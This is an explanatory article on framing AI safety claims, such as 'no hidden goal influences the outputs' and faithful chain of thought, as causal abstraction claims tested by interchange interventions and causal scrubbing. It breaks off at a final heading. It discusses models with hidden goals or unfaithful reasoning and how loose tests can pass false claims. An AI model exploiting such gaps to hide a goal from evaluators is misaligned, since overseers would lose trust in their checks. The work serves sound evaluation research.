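# Stating safety properties of model reasoning as causal abstraction claims

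## Causal models, interventions and what it means for one to abstract another

Causal abstraction is a theory of when a simple causal description of a system correctly describes a more complicated one. It comes out of the general study of causality, where the complicated system might be an electorate, the weather or a brain. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to work out which algorithm a trained neural network runs, have since adopted it as a way of making their findings exact. It can do the same for claims about AI safety, at least when the claim concerns how a model arrives at its outputs. Here are three such claims in plain English:

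- "Refusal depends only on harmfulness." Whether a language model turns down a request is a matter of whether the request is harmful. Nothing else about the request (its tone, its language, who seems to be asking) has any effect of its own.
- "No hidden goal influences the outputs." The model has no undisclosed objective that shapes what it writes.
- "The stated reasoning is the causal route to the answer." Many models write out a chain of thought before they answer, and the claim is that the answer really does come from that text.

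A developer might use sentences like these in a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated setting. Each sentence would be one step in the argument, and the argument can be no stronger than the evidence for that step.

Running the model on many inputs and checking its outputs can disprove a claim. If a model refuses one of two equally harmful requests and grants the other, the refusal claim is false. But output tests couldn't establish any of the three claims, even if they covered every possible input.

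Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, describe two toy circuits that take four binary inputs, a, b, c and d, and compute whether (a equals b) equals (c equals d). The first circuit stores whether a equals b in a variable B1 and whether c equals d in B2, then checks whether B1 and B2 agree. The second also stores whether a equals b, in a variable D1, but it computes the whole answer directly from the four inputs in another variable, D2, and copies D2 to the output. The two circuits agree on all sixteen inputs, but they respond differently to interventions. Flipping B1 flips the first circuit's output, while flipping D1 leaves the second's unchanged because that output doesn't depend on D1.

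So "the output depends on the stored comparison of a and b" is true of one circuit and false of the other, and you could not tell which is which even by testing every output. Like D1, a chain of thought could track the problem correctly on every run and still have no effect on the output. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) makes the general point that a system's behaviour amounts to a causal model in which the input connects directly to the output, with nothing in between. The paper criticises LIME, a popular method that explains a network by fitting a simple model to its behaviour around one input, because LIME gives identical explanations for networks that behave alike but work differently inside.

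### Causal models and interventions

A *causal model* is a set of variables together with rules that compute the values of some variables from others. *Abstracting Causal Models* (Beckers and Halpern, 2018) divides the variables into exogenous ones, whose values come from outside the model, and endogenous ones, whose values the rules determine. If no variable depends on itself in a loop, each choice of exogenous values gives every endogenous variable exactly one value.

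An *intervention* sets a variable to a chosen value and recomputes everything downstream. Formally, it replaces that variable's rule with a constant and leaves all the other rules unchanged. Intervening differs from observing because it leaves upstream variables as they were. For example, hosing down a street does not make it rain, although seeing a wet street is evidence of rain.

The forward pass of a neural network, meaning one run from input to output, is a causal model in exactly this sense. The variables are the activations of the neurons, and the rule for each neuron is a weighted sum of activations in the layer before, passed through some fixed function. Geiger, Harding and Icard give a network for the equality task that is small enough to run by hand. It has four inputs, two hidden layers of four neurons and one output. The fixed function is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone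 and turns negative ones into 0. With the matrices multiplied out, the rules are:

- First hidden layer: h1 = ReLU(a − b), h2 = ReLU(b − a), h3 = ReLU(c − d), h4 = ReLU(d − c).
- Second hidden layer: g1 = ReLU(h1 + h2 − h3 − h4), g2 = ReLU(h3 + h4 − h1 − h2), g3 = ReLU(h1 + h2), g4 = ReLU(h3 + h4).
- Output: y = ReLU(g1 + g2 − 0.99·g3 − 0.99·g4), where 0 means "yes" and anything above 0 means "no".

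(The paper prints the last two weights as plain 0.99. They have to be negative, or the network would output 1.98, a "no", for the input 1, 0, 1, 0, where both pairs are unequal and the right answer is "yes".)

A large language model differs from this in size and in the details of its rules. It also runs one pass for every token (a word or piece of a word) that it writes. Each token becomes part of the input to later passes, so the words of a chain of thought are variables in the causal model too. As Geiger and colleagues point out, an experimenter can measure and set a network's activations with perfect precision, which nobody can do with a brain or an economy. But we still lack a description of the network that a person can understand.

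### When one model abstracts another

The *low-level model* is the network, treated as a causal model of its activations. The *high-level model* is a small, readable model that is claimed to describe the network. For the network above, the natural candidate is the circuit with B1 and B2, and we need to say what must be true for that claim to be correct.

Beckers and Halpern illustrate the idea with an election in which 99 voters decide on a proposition and the campaign can run any combination of two advertisements. The low-level model has a variable for each vote, each advertisement and the vote total. The high-level model keeps the advertisement variables, replaces the individual votes with the totals for three groups of 33 similar voters, and replaces the overall total with a variable for which side won.

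Two maps connect these models. The state map, τ, takes a complete low-level state to a complete high-level state, here by adding up the votes in each group. The intervention map, ω, takes a low-level intervention to the corresponding high-level intervention. Running the first advertisement is the same intervention at both levels, and setting all 33 votes in a group corresponds to setting that group's total. Setting only voter 3's vote doesn't fix any total, so it has no corresponding high-level intervention and ω is undefined for it.

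The requirement on the two maps is an equation. For a low-level model L, a high-level model H and every intervention i on which ω is defined,

τ(the state of L after i) = the state of H after ω(i).

We can get from a low-level intervention to a high-level state in two ways. One is to intervene in the detailed model L, let it recompute, and translate the result into a state of the simple model H. The other is to translate the intervention into one on H and carry it out there. H abstracts L only if both methods always give the same high-level state.

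That leaves a loophole if whoever makes the claim may choose ω freely, as an example from Beckers and Halpern shows. Two models have the same binary variables, X1 and X2. In one model X2 copies X1, and in the other the variables are unconnected. Suppose the only interventions allowed are setting X1 in the copying model and setting both variables to the same value in the unconnected one. If ω matches each intervention in one model with its counterpart in the other, and the states are left as they are, the two models agree perfectly. A model with a causal link then passes as equivalent to a model without one. Several safety claims assert that some link does *not* exist, and this kind of agreement could not establish them.

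Their remedy is to let τ determine ω. A low-level intervention corresponds to a high-level one exactly when the low-level states compatible with the former translate, taken together, into all and only the high-level states compatible with the latter. In the example τ leaves every state unchanged, so ω has to leave every intervention unchanged too, and the false equivalence disappears. H is then a *τ-abstraction* of L if three conditions hold:

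- every high-level state has some low-level state behind it;
- the exogenous values of L translate into those of H (again with none left over) in such a way that the two-routes equation holds for all of them;
- the high-level interventions under consideration are exactly those that ω yields from the low-level ones.

The abstraction is *strong* if every possible high-level intervention has a low-level counterpart.

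Most work on neural networks starts from a narrower notion, *constructive abstraction*. The low-level variables are divided into separate groups, one for each high-level variable, plus a possibly empty group of variables with no high-level counterpart. Each high-level variable has its own map from the activations in its group to its value, and, as *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) observes, these maps together determine τ. Beckers and Halpern conjectured that, under some minor technical conditions, every strong abstraction is constructive. *Causal Abstractions, Categorically Unified* (2025) presents strong abstractions that are not, so requiring separate groups seems to be an extra assumption.

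The *alignment map* is the function that assigns parts of the network to high-level variables, and the parts it leaves unassigned are the *unmapped remainder*. In the small network, B1 corresponds to the pair of neurons h1 and h2, and has the value "equal" when their activations match. B2 corresponds to h3 and h4 in the same way, and the answer corresponds to y. The whole second hidden layer is unmapped remainder, even though every effect of h1 on y runs through it.

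Lorenz and Tull (2026), in *Causal and Compositional Abstraction*, show that a single consistency condition of the two-routes type covers constructive abstraction and several of its relatives. They also say there is no consensus on which notion suits which situation. Anyone making a safety claim therefore has to specify which notion it relies on.

### One interchange intervention by hand

Testing the equation requires choosing values for the intervention, and arbitrary values can be misleading. If h1 and h2 are both set to 5, the two activations match, so the alignment map maps them to "a equals b". But the next layer adds them and treats the sum, 10, as a large difference between a and b. No input of 0s and 1s puts the network in this state, so the resulting mismatch should not count against the high-level model.

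An *interchange intervention* avoids the problem by taking its values from real runs. During a run on one input (the *base*), it sets a variable to the value that variable takes on another input (the *source*). Geiger and colleagues treat the more common name, "activation patching", as a synonym.

In the base input 1, 1, 0, 1, a equals b but c differs from d, so B1 is "equal", B2 is "unequal" and the answer is "no". In the source input 1, 0, 0, 0, B1 is "unequal" and B2 is "equal", so the answer is again "no". Interchanging B1 replaces its base value with its source value, "unequal", while B2 keeps its base value, also "unequal". The two now agree, so the high-level model predicts "yes", an answer that neither input produces by itself.

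In the network, the base run gives first-layer activations (h1, h2, h3, h4) of 0, 0, 0, 1. The second layer is then 0, 1, 0, 1, and y = 1 − 0.99 = 0.01, a "no". The source run gives 1, 0, 0, 0 in the first layer and, again, an output of 0.01. For the intervention, run the base but overwrite h1 and h2 with the source's values, 1 and 0. The first layer becomes 1, 0, 0, 1. From there everything recomputes:

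- g1 = ReLU(1 + 0 − 0 − 1) = 0
- g2 = ReLU(0 + 1 − 1 − 0) = 0
- g3 = ReLU(1 + 0) = 1
- g4 = ReLU(0 + 1) = 1
- y = ReLU(0 + 0 − 0.99 − 0.99) = 0

The output is 0, a "yes", as predicted. This is much better evidence than a correct answer on an ordinary input, because a network that computed the answer another way, and merely recorded "a equals b" in h1 and h2, would still have output "no".

### Interchange intervention accuracy

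A single successful interchange intervention could be luck. *Interchange intervention accuracy* (IIA) is the share of interchange interventions after which the network and the high-level model give the same output. The table below shows five pairs, interchanging B1 in each. For comparison, the last column tests a wrong alignment map, which assigns B1 to h1 alone and leaves h2 unmapped.

| Base | Source | High-level prediction | Network, h1 and h2 replaced | Network, h1 alone replaced |
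|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 0, 1 | 1, 0, 0, 0 | yes | 0 (yes) | 0 (yes) |
| 1, 1, 0, 1 | 0, 1, 0, 0 | yes | 0 (yes) | 0.01 (no) |
| 0, 1, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 1, 0 | yes | 0 (yes) | 0.01 (no) |
| 1, 0, 1, 0 | 1, 1, 0, 0 | no | 0.01 (no) | 0.01 (no) |
| 0, 0, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 0, 1 | yes | 0 (yes) | 0 (yes) |

The correct alignment map has an IIA of 5/5, or 1.0, and the wrong one has an IIA of 3/5, or 0.6. The wrong map fails in the second row because h1 is active only when a is greater than b, so the source input (0, 1) does not activate it.

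With binary inputs there are only 256 possible pairs of base and source. Over all of them, the correct map still scores 1.0 and the wrong one scores 176 out of 256, about 0.69. That is less impressive than it may sound, because replacing nothing would score 0.5, since half of all sources have the same value of B1 as the base. Such pairs, like the one in the last row of the table, are uninformative.

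The score also depends on the *intervention distribution*, the rule the tester uses to draw interventions. If every source began with 1, 0, the wrong map would score 1.0. If base and source are always the same input, IIA reduces to ordinary accuracy, as Geiger and colleagues note, and any alignment map passes as long as the network answers correctly. They therefore formally define IIA as the expected rate of agreement over interventions drawn from a stated distribution.

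A toy case can be checked without sampling. Geiger and colleagues built a larger network for the same task, with three shapes in place of 0 and 1. It has 81 inputs, 6,561 pairs of base and source, and 531,441 ways to draw B1 and B2 from two different sources during a run on a third input. Their code verifies the two-routes equation for all of this network's interventions. Nobody can enumerate a language model's inputs, let alone the pairs, so any IIA for a language model is an estimate from a sample.

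### Variables that no group of neurons carries

This worked because the network was designed to give B1 its own two neurons. Training by gradient descent tends to produce networks in which several quantities share the same neurons. Another example from Geiger and colleagues shows why this is a problem. A tiny model takes two binary inputs, x1 and x2, and outputs 1 only if both are 1. Between input and output, two neurons store the inputs as a point in the plane, rotated by 20 degrees, so each neuron holds a mixture of both inputs. The output rule undoes the rotation and checks whether the two recovered values add up to 2.

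Suppose the base input is x1 = 0, x2 = 1 and the source input is x1 = 1, x2 = 0, and the aim is to copy only x1 from the source into the base. That should give x1 = 1 and x2 = 1, for which the predicted output is 1. The neurons hold (0.34, 0.94) in the base run and (0.94, −0.34) in the source run. Copying the first neuron across gives (0.94, 0.94). Rotating back gives x1 = 0.56 and x2 = 1.20, which add up to about 1.77, and the output is 0. The intervention has changed x2, which should have stayed at 1, and has moved x1 only about halfway to 1. Copying the second neuron instead would be no better, and copying both would also copy the source's x2.

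The fix is to rotate the activations back, exchange the first coordinate, and rotate forward again. The neurons now hold (1.28, 0.60), the recovered values add up to 2, and the output is 1, as predicted. This is a *distributed interchange intervention*. In the corresponding relation, *distributed abstraction*, the high-level model is a constructive abstraction of the network after a change of coordinates. Its variables correspond to directions in activation space, which need not align with any neurons. The definition of IIA stays the same.

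Trained networks seem to need such a rotation. Geiger, Harding and Icard report that when researchers trained a network on the equality task, they couldn't find the circuit with B1 and B2 in any grouping of its neurons, but they found it after rotating one hidden layer.

Rotations change the variables only modestly, and allowing freer changes can hide real differences between circuits. In the second circuit from the beginning, D1 is idle. Suppose we rename D1 as B1 and define B2 as whether D1 and D2 agree. This relabelling is one-to-one, so it loses no information, but Geiger, Harding and Icard show that it turns the idle circuit into exactly the circuit that uses the comparison of a and b. This happens because intervening on B1 also changes the rule for D2. With enough freedom in the alignment map, interventions can therefore fail to distinguish the two circuits, just as output tests did.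 How to find an alignment map, and which maps to forbid, needs separate treatment.

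## Writing a safety sentence as a claim that a test could refute

Suppose a hospital wants a language model to answer questions about one drug, and the developer promises that "the dosage the assistant gives depends on the patient's stated weight, not on the name". Two people could agree on every fact about the assistant and still disagree about whether this sentence is true, because it doesn't specify what counts as depending, which requests it covers, or how many exceptions are allowed.

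*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) sets out what makes a claim about a model's internals falsifiable. The claim has to concern something in the network that stays stable from one test to the next, it has to predict what interventions will do, and it has to be clear which results would count as failure. With causal abstraction, meeting these conditions takes seven decisions. Here they are for the dosage sentence:

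| Part of the claim | Dosage example |
|---|---|
| 1. Variables and rules | Stated weight S, name N, weight band W and dose D. W is "light" below 20 kg, "medium" from 20 kg to just under 40 kg, and "heavy" from 40 kg up. D is 100 mg for light, 200 mg for medium and 400 mg for heavy. No rule uses N. |
| 2. Meanings and labels | S is the patient's mass, whatever unit the prompt uses. N is the patient's first name. D is the number the assistant writes next. Two pharmacists label every prompt before the assistant runs on it. |
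| 3. Permitted alignment maps | For W: at most eight directions in the activations of layer 15 (of 40) at the prompt's last token, after a rotation that the tester fits on other prompts. For N: the words of the name in the prompt. |
| 4. Inputs | English requests about one patient of 5 to 100 kg, ending in "Dose in mg:". Names come from a fixed list of 500. Age varies separately from weight. |
| 5. Intervention distribution | Base and source differ in name and in weight band, and every ordered pair of bands is equally common. A third of the interventions interchange W, a third N, and a third both. |
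| 6. Agreement and threshold | The same dose as the high-level model in at least 99% of each kind of intervention, and never more than double the predicted dose. |
| 7. Version and setting | The March release with the hospital's system prompt, no access to patient records, and no randomness in how it picks words. |

Suppose the base prompt is about Anna, who weighs 15 kg, and the source prompt is about Robert, who weighs 50 kg. Without interventions, the high-level model gives Anna 100 mg and Robert 400 mg. Interchanging W should change Anna's dose to 400 mg, interchanging N should leave it at 100 mg, and interchanging both should change it to 400 mg. Any other dose counts against the claim.

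The claim compares weight with one named alternative. Saying "only on the weight" would rule out every other factor, including those nobody thought to list, which would make the claim much harder to test.

### How a false claim passes when one part is missing

Without a rule for the dose, "depends on the weight" is also true of an assistant that gives heavier patients smaller doses. It is less clear how much of a high-level model the tester needs to write down. Muratore and Mathis (2026), in *Programmable Semantic Interventions*, point out that IIA is calculated using only the high-level model's output, not its variables, rules or arrows. They therefore replace the full algorithm with a list of possible answers and a rule for which answer an interchange should produce. Here, the list would be the three doses, and the rule would be "the base patient gets the source patient's dose".

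The method takes the expected answers from the network itself, so it needs no answer key. On science questions, it tracked the model's own answers, including the wrong ones, better than a subspace trained on correct answers did. This helps find out what an answer depends on, but it wouldn't be enough for the hospital, because an assistant that always swapped the doses for light and heavy patients would pass.

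Leaving the meaning of "weight" open has similar effects. Suppose the assistant ignores units and treats a child of 50 pounds (about 23 kg) as weighing 50 kg, so the child gets 400 mg instead of 200 mg. The claim passes if "weight" means the number in the prompt but fails if it means the patient's mass. The pharmacists have to label the prompts before anyone sees the doses. Otherwise, a tester can explain away each failure by deciding that the weight was unclear.

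These labels also determine what the activations mean. In the procedure that Geiger and colleagues define, the tester runs a prompt, and the activations at the mapped location take the value that the high-level model has for that prompt. If a patient of 19 kg and a patient of 21 kg produced identical activations there, those activations would have to mean both "light" and "medium", and the abstraction would fail for that alignment map.

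The test can show almost nothing if the tester is free to choose any alignment map. The tester could assign W to the whole last layer, where the activations already determine the dose. Copying them from source to base would then always produce the source's dose, whatever the assistant had based it on, and the score for W would be the assistant's ordinary accuracy on the source prompts. The tester could also assign N to activations that have no effect on anything, and interchanging them would never change the dose. The table therefore maps N to the words of the prompt, where every effect of the stated name has to begin.

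Philosophers faced this problem long before language models existed. One early proposal held that a physical system carries out a computation whenever some mapping links the system's states to the computation's states. Geiger, Harding and Icard recount that a series of "triviality arguments" convinced many philosophers this condition was too permissive. For a related reason, Muratore and Mathis allow only linear maps, because success with a nonlinear map shows less.

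The choice of inputs matters because heavier children are usually older. If the test prompts follow that pattern, an assistant that ignores weight and doses by age can get every answer right. It can also pass the interchange test if the tester fits the map on the same kind of prompts, since the directions labelled "weight" may encode age. The tester can detect this error by using prompts that vary age separately from weight.

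Even with good inputs, the tester can intervene in the wrong places. Suppose the assistant gives 100 mg if the patient is light *or* if the patient's name is Timmy. Renaming a Timmy who weighs 15 kg changes nothing, because his weight is enough for the low dose. A tester who changed names only for light patients would conclude that names have no effect. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) describes the general problem, which is that counterfactual tests can miss some causes when several are each sufficient for an effect. The interventions in the table would reveal the name's effect, because giving the 15 kg Timmy a heavy patient's W leaves his dose at 100 mg when the high-level model predicts 400 mg.

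Uninformative pairs can inflate the score here even more than they did in the equality network. If 90% of patients are medium, 5% light and 5% heavy, two patients drawn at random share a band 81.5% of the time. An alignment map that assigned W to useless activations would score 0.815, provided the assistant usually gives the right dose. Under the table's distribution, the same map would score 0 on the interventions that interchange W alone. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) makes this sensitivity to the intervention distribution explicit in experiments on image classifiers and GPT-2 Small.

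Geiger and colleagues leave the measure of agreement to the tester, who chooses how to score a mismatch, which statistic of the scores to report and where to put the cutoff. In one of their examples, the low-level model adds two whole numbers, and the high-level model rounds each number down to a multiple of 10 before adding. The high-level model's answer is 10 lower than the true sum rounded down whenever the last digits add up to 10 or more. That happens 45% of the time, so the average error is 4.5 and the largest is 10.

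High average agreement with the high-level model does not rule out a fatal error at the hospital. An assistant that gives one patient in 200 ten times the right dose can still agree with the model 99.5% of the time. The table therefore also limits the size of any single error. It sets a separate threshold for each kind of intervention because changing the name could otherwise change the dose in 2.5% of the interventions on N alone, and the overall score would still be above 99% if everything else agreed. How many interventions it takes to support a figure like 99% is a separate statistical question.

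The tester should choose the threshold before seeing any results. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) explains that when a claim misses a preset numerical threshold, it has failed in a specific way, and nobody can quietly replace it with a weaker claim that happens to pass. The paper credits such thresholds with three of its most useful results. One was that attribution patching, a fast method for estimating the effects of activation patching, ranked those effects in roughly reverse order near the end of training.

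Finally, "the assistant" has to refer to a specific version. Suppose the developer tests the March release, but the hospital installs a June release that can look up patient records by name. The patient's name may now change the dose, even though the findings about the March release are still true.

### Four statements of increasing strength

I list the following statements by how much they reveal about how the assistant arrives at the dose. People often treat them as interchangeable evidence for a sentence like the developer's.

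1. Changing the name in the prompt does not change the dose.
2. A probe, meaning a simple classifier trained on the assistant's activations, can read the patient's weight band from them.
3. Changing the weight band in those activations changes the dose.
4. The whole high-level model abstracts the assistant.

If the abstraction holds exactly, the other three statements are also true for the inputs it covers. The alignment map shows how to read the weight band, and the high-level model predicts what happens when the band or the name changes. But no statement in the list implies the one after it, as a few imaginary assistants show.

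An assistant that always answers "200 mg" never changes the dose when the name changes. Its answer doesn't depend on the weight either, so the weight band need not be readable at layer 15.

Another assistant sets the dose by the patient's age, but then repeats the patient's weight in its next sentence. If it carries the weight forward for that purpose, a probe could read the weight band almost perfectly. Changing the band in the activations would change the repeated weight but not the dose, so the stored weight has no causal role in setting the dose, just as D1 had none in the second equality circuit.

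An assistant could instead store the weight band in two places, look up a dose for each copy and give the average. On ordinary prompts the copies agree, so the dose is always right and the name never matters. A probe can read either copy. If the tester changes one copy from light to heavy, the dose rises from 100 mg to 250 mg, so the weight band in those activations does affect the dose. But the high-level model predicts 400 mg, so the abstraction fails even though the first three statements are true of this assistant.

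A changed dose can also be misleading if the intervention works through a route the network doesn't normally use. In 2023 Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues argued that interchanging subspaces can create "interpretability illusions" of this kind. *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024) objects that even intuitive and desirable explanations can meet their definition of an illusion. Whoever is right, "changing it there changes the output" is too vague to determine which successful interventions to discount.

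### Naming what the evidence can't distinguish

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a paper from February 2026, argue that researchers should state interpretability claims in the language of causal inference. They want each claim to specify three things:

- The *estimand* is the quantity that would answer the question if someone could compute it exactly. For the dosage claim, that means the rates of agreement over all the stated inputs and interventions, along with the largest error.
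- The *intervention class* is the set of manipulations that the claim is about, here the permitted interchanges of W and N.
- The *equivalence class* is the set of hypotheses that the available evidence can't tell apart.

The seven parts cover the estimand and the intervention class, but a tester could fill them all in without considering the equivalence class. In the dosage example, that class includes "dose about to be given" as a rival to "weight band". Each weight band has its own dose, so the two variables match on every prompt that the assistant answers correctly, and interchanging either one should have the same effect on the answer. Requiring an early layer makes the rival less likely but doesn't exclude it. The tester could distinguish the two by interchanging the same activations and then asking about a second drug with different cutoffs. Joshi and colleagues compare this to two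 iron filings, one of them magnetised, which look and weigh the same but can be told apart with a magnet.

They also sort claims by the three rungs of computer scientist Judea Pearl's causal ladder: association, intervention and counterfactuals. Their running example is refusal. If a layer's activations predict refusal, that shows only that refusal can be decoded from that layer. If overwriting the activations makes the model refuse, that shows an effect under the tested conditions, but not that this is *the* refusal mechanism or that it will withstand new jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around refusal). The counterfactual question is what change to the activations would have made the model refuse in a single run where the prompt got past refusal.

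The paper classifies interchange interventions inconsistently. An appendix counts them as interventional, because they test agreement across pairs of inputs and don't carry out the formal steps of a counterfactual for one individual case. The checklist at the end counts them as counterfactual. The distinction matters less for a network than for a patient, because a tester can rerun the same prompt with one activation changed, while nobody can go back and give the same patient a different drug. It is harder to generalize from those runs to prompts that nobody has tried, or to conclude that no other mechanism is involved.

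Joshi and colleagues examined 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers to see how often the wording went beyond the evidence. A language model, Claude Opus 4.5, did the initial coding under human oversight. In 53.5% of the claims, the wording could suggest a higher rung than the method reached. I would not rely on that figure. When seven language models repeated the coding from a fixed prompt, their rates ranged from 34% to 66%. The codebook also puts "encodes" on the top rung, while the paper's checklist puts "X encodes Y" on the bottom one. The researchers stress that they measured how readers might interpret the wording, not whether the findings were wrong.

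A more basic objection is that none of this is necessary. Joshi and colleagues discuss the pragmatic view of Neel Nanda and colleagues, who propose choosing proxy tasks that resemble the real goal and judging progress by results on those tasks. Under this approach, the hospital would only check the assistant's doses on realistic prompts. Joshi and colleagues answer that success on a proxy supports a broader conclusion only if it rules out internal explanations that would succeed on the proxy and fail on the real task. Dosing by age is one such explanation. A pragmatist could detect it without examining the model's internals, by adding prompts about unusually heavy or light children, but would first have to think of age as a rival explanation.

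There seems to be no published reply aimed directly at the paper. The closest is *Position* (May 2026), in which Lin and Liu make a similar demand. Their slogan, "Validation is not identification," means that a high score on a test doesn't by itself show that the proposed mechanism is the cause. They want authors to state whether a claim is causal, name the strategy meant to establish it, list the assumptions, test at least one, and explain how the conclusions would change if an assumption failed.

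Lin and Liu audited ten papers and found that none had a section devoted to such assumptions, though six discussed some assumptions in part. They report the same absence in a second sample of 30 papers, but those coders worked from titles, abstracts and publication details, which could hardly have contained such a section. The ten-paper audit is better evidence, although the sample was not random and one person did the coding.

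Causal abstraction claims rest on two assumptions that usually go unstated. One is that the match between the network and the high-level model survives intervention, which an interchange test examines directly. The other is that the search for an alignment map has found a real alignment and not a statistical artefact. The developer can state in advance that if the second assumption failed, the results for W would no longer support the claim about weight. The interventions on N alone would still count, because they change only the name in the prompt and don't rely on the search.

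## Claims that say "only" or "no"

Suppose the hospital's developer now promises that the dose depends *only* on the patient's stated weight. This is an *exclusivity claim*, because it also rules out any other influence on the dose. To show that the assistant uses weight at all, a tester needs just one alignment map under which interventions turn out as predicted, even if ten other maps fail.

"No hidden goal influences the outputs" is an *absence claim*. It covers every variable that would count as a hidden goal, anywhere in the network. Failed searches don't prove such a claim, because another search might still find something. The claim must also limit which alignment maps are allowed, because a tester with enough freedom in choosing the map could find a "hidden goal" in almost any network.

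An exclusivity claim can establish an absence claim without a search for every possible goal. If a model's outputs depend only on a few named variables, no goal outside those variables influences them, whatever it might look like. Most of the work is therefore in showing that the parts of the network not mapped to those variables don't affect the outputs.

### What the definition requires of the remainder

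The formal definition already includes this requirement, although it is easy to miss. Suppose an intervention sets part of the remainder, R, to some value r, and apply the matching rule from Beckers and Halpern, which translates every low-level state compatible with the intervention. The mapped activations can still be anything, and the translation τ ignores R, so the result is the set of *all* high-level states. The only high-level intervention compatible with all of them is the empty one, which sets nothing. The two-routes equation then gives

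τ(the state of L after setting R to r) = the state of H with no intervention = τ(the state of L with no intervention).

So the exclusivity claim requires that setting the remainder leave every high-level variable unchanged, including the output. By the same argument, if we also set a mapped variable, setting the remainder must make no further difference.

The mapped activations must meet a similar requirement. If two activation patterns both mean "light", replacing one with the other must not change the dose. Otherwise, the activations that the tester labelled "weight band" could also carry a hidden influence on the dose.

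Whether a claim that says "only" or "no" holds depends on which interventions it allows, as an example from Beckers and Halpern shows. Their low-level model has an object's velocity, height and mass, and their high-level model has its kinetic and potential energy. Fixing the mass still leaves every combination of energies possible, so it corresponds to the empty high-level intervention, which leaves both energies unchanged. But doubling the mass of a moving object above the ground doubles both energies, so the two models disagree. Beckers and Halpern restore the abstraction by disallowing interventions on mass alone.

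The other example is more worrying for safety. Three unconnected binary variables, X1, X2 and X3, determine two high-level variables: Y1 is 1 if X1 or X3 is 1, and Y2 is 1 if X2 or X3 is 1. Setting X3 to 0 corresponds to the empty intervention, yet it can change both Y1 and Y2 from 1 to 0. The abstraction holds if every allowed intervention sets X3 to 0. If X3 were a hidden switch, this would amount to certifying that the switch has no influence after testing only with it off.

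However, a definition that allows every intervention on the remainder is too strict. In the small equality network, the unmapped second hidden layer carries the effects of B1 and B2 to the answer. On the input 1, 1, 0, 1, setting g2 to 0 changes the answer from "no" to "yes", so the correct high-level model fails this definition.

We want to vary the part of the remainder that runs alongside the named variables, not the part that passes on their effects. One solution is to choose a layer that every path from input to output passes through, treat everything after it as a single computation, and apply the requirement to the part of that layer outside the named variables. In a language model, the layer must include the activations at every token, because later layers can use activations from earlier tokens.

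### What the usual tests leave out

An ordinary interchange intervention leaves the remainder at the values the base prompt gave it. Lorenz and Tull distinguish *downward* abstractions, which assign a low-level counterpart to each high-level intervention, from *upward* ones, which translate low-level interventions into high-level ones. They argue that the common notions of causal abstraction are more fundamentally downward. But a downward abstraction doesn't need a high-level counterpart for an intervention on the remainder, so anyone making an exclusivity claim has to add those interventions explicitly.

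Ordinary tests still provide some evidence about the remainder, because different base prompts give it different values. Putting Anna's weight band into Robert's run produces the same activations in that layer as putting Robert's remainder into Anna's run. If Anna's band leads to 100 mg whichever patient supplies the base prompt, then swapping the whole remainder among those prompts has no effect. But these tests provide no evidence about factors that all the prompts share, and they always swap the remainder as a whole.

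A tester might instead go through the remainder one component at a time. That fails when components are redundant. Suppose H1 and H2 both carry a hidden influence, and the network combines them as R = max(H1, H2). On some prompt, both are 1:

| Intervention | H1 | H2 | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Set H1 to 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Set H2 to 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Set both to 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

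Changing H1 and H2 one at a time would suggest that R depends on neither, even though together they determine R. Beckers and Halpern's definition of dependence avoids this mistake. R depends on H1 if changing H1 changes R under *some* setting of the other variables, and H2 = 0 is such a setting.

Checking that definition directly soon becomes impractical. Among 1,000 components there are 499,500 pairs and about 166 million triples, and testing every triple would still miss an influence with four copies. Changing everything that should be irrelevant under the claim at the same time takes less computation.

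### Causal scrubbing

Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022) turns this into a general procedure. The tester supplies the network's computation as a graph, a smaller, readable graph, and a map from the readable graph's nodes to the network's nodes. The tester may first rewrite the network's graph, for example by grouping several steps into one, as long as the rewritten graph computes the same outputs on the data.

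Suppose the readable graph for the hospital's assistant has an arrow from stated weight to weight band and another from weight band to dose. One run of the procedure goes as follows:

1. Draw a reference prompt at random. Here it is about Anna, who weighs 15 kg and should get 100 mg.
2. Start at the dose and work backwards. The weight band matters, so draw another prompt with the same band, say Ben's at 12 kg, to supply it.
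3. For everything else that feeds into the dose, use the activations from one random prompt, say Robert's at 50 kg.
4. Work out Ben's weight band in the same way. Take the stated weight from another prompt about a 12 kg patient, Carla, and everything else that feeds into the band from a random prompt about David, who weighs 70 kg.
5. Let the network compute the dose from this mixture and compare the result with the right answer for Anna.
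6. Repeat many times and compare the average performance with that of the untouched network.

If the claim is true, the assistant should still give 100 mg, despite the activations from much heavier patients. If the assistant also reads the weight somewhere else, Robert's 50 kg may raise the dose. Using Ben's weight band instead of Anna's checks that only the band matters, not other information stored with it. With only one arrow, this would be an ordinary interchange intervention with a particular choice of base and source. The procedure becomes more demanding as the readable graph grows, because it replaces activations at every level in the same run.

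The replacement values come from real prompts, as they do in interchange interventions. Other researchers often set a component to zero or to its average, but a network may depend on the component's usual values even if it doesn't matter which prompt they came from. Redwood Research test only whether the component carries *information* relevant to the behaviour. Resampling suits that question because it keeps the usual values but breaks their connection to the current prompt.

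Resampling can detect only influences that vary across the data, so it can't establish that a model has no hidden goal. If such a goal is active to the same degree on every prompt in the dataset, every replacement carries it too, and the behaviour doesn't change.

How the tester draws replacements also matters. Suppose H1 and H2 are copies of each other that equal 1 on half of all prompts, including the reference prompt. Drawing their replacements from separate prompts turns both off a quarter of the time, while drawing them from the same prompt does so half the time. With ten copies, the chance of turning them all off is 1 in 1,024 with separate prompts and still 1 in 2 with the same prompt. Redwood Research uses one random prompt for all the irrelevant inputs to a given node for a different reason. Otherwise, the result would depend on whether someone had represented those inputs as one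 node or several.

### How well it works

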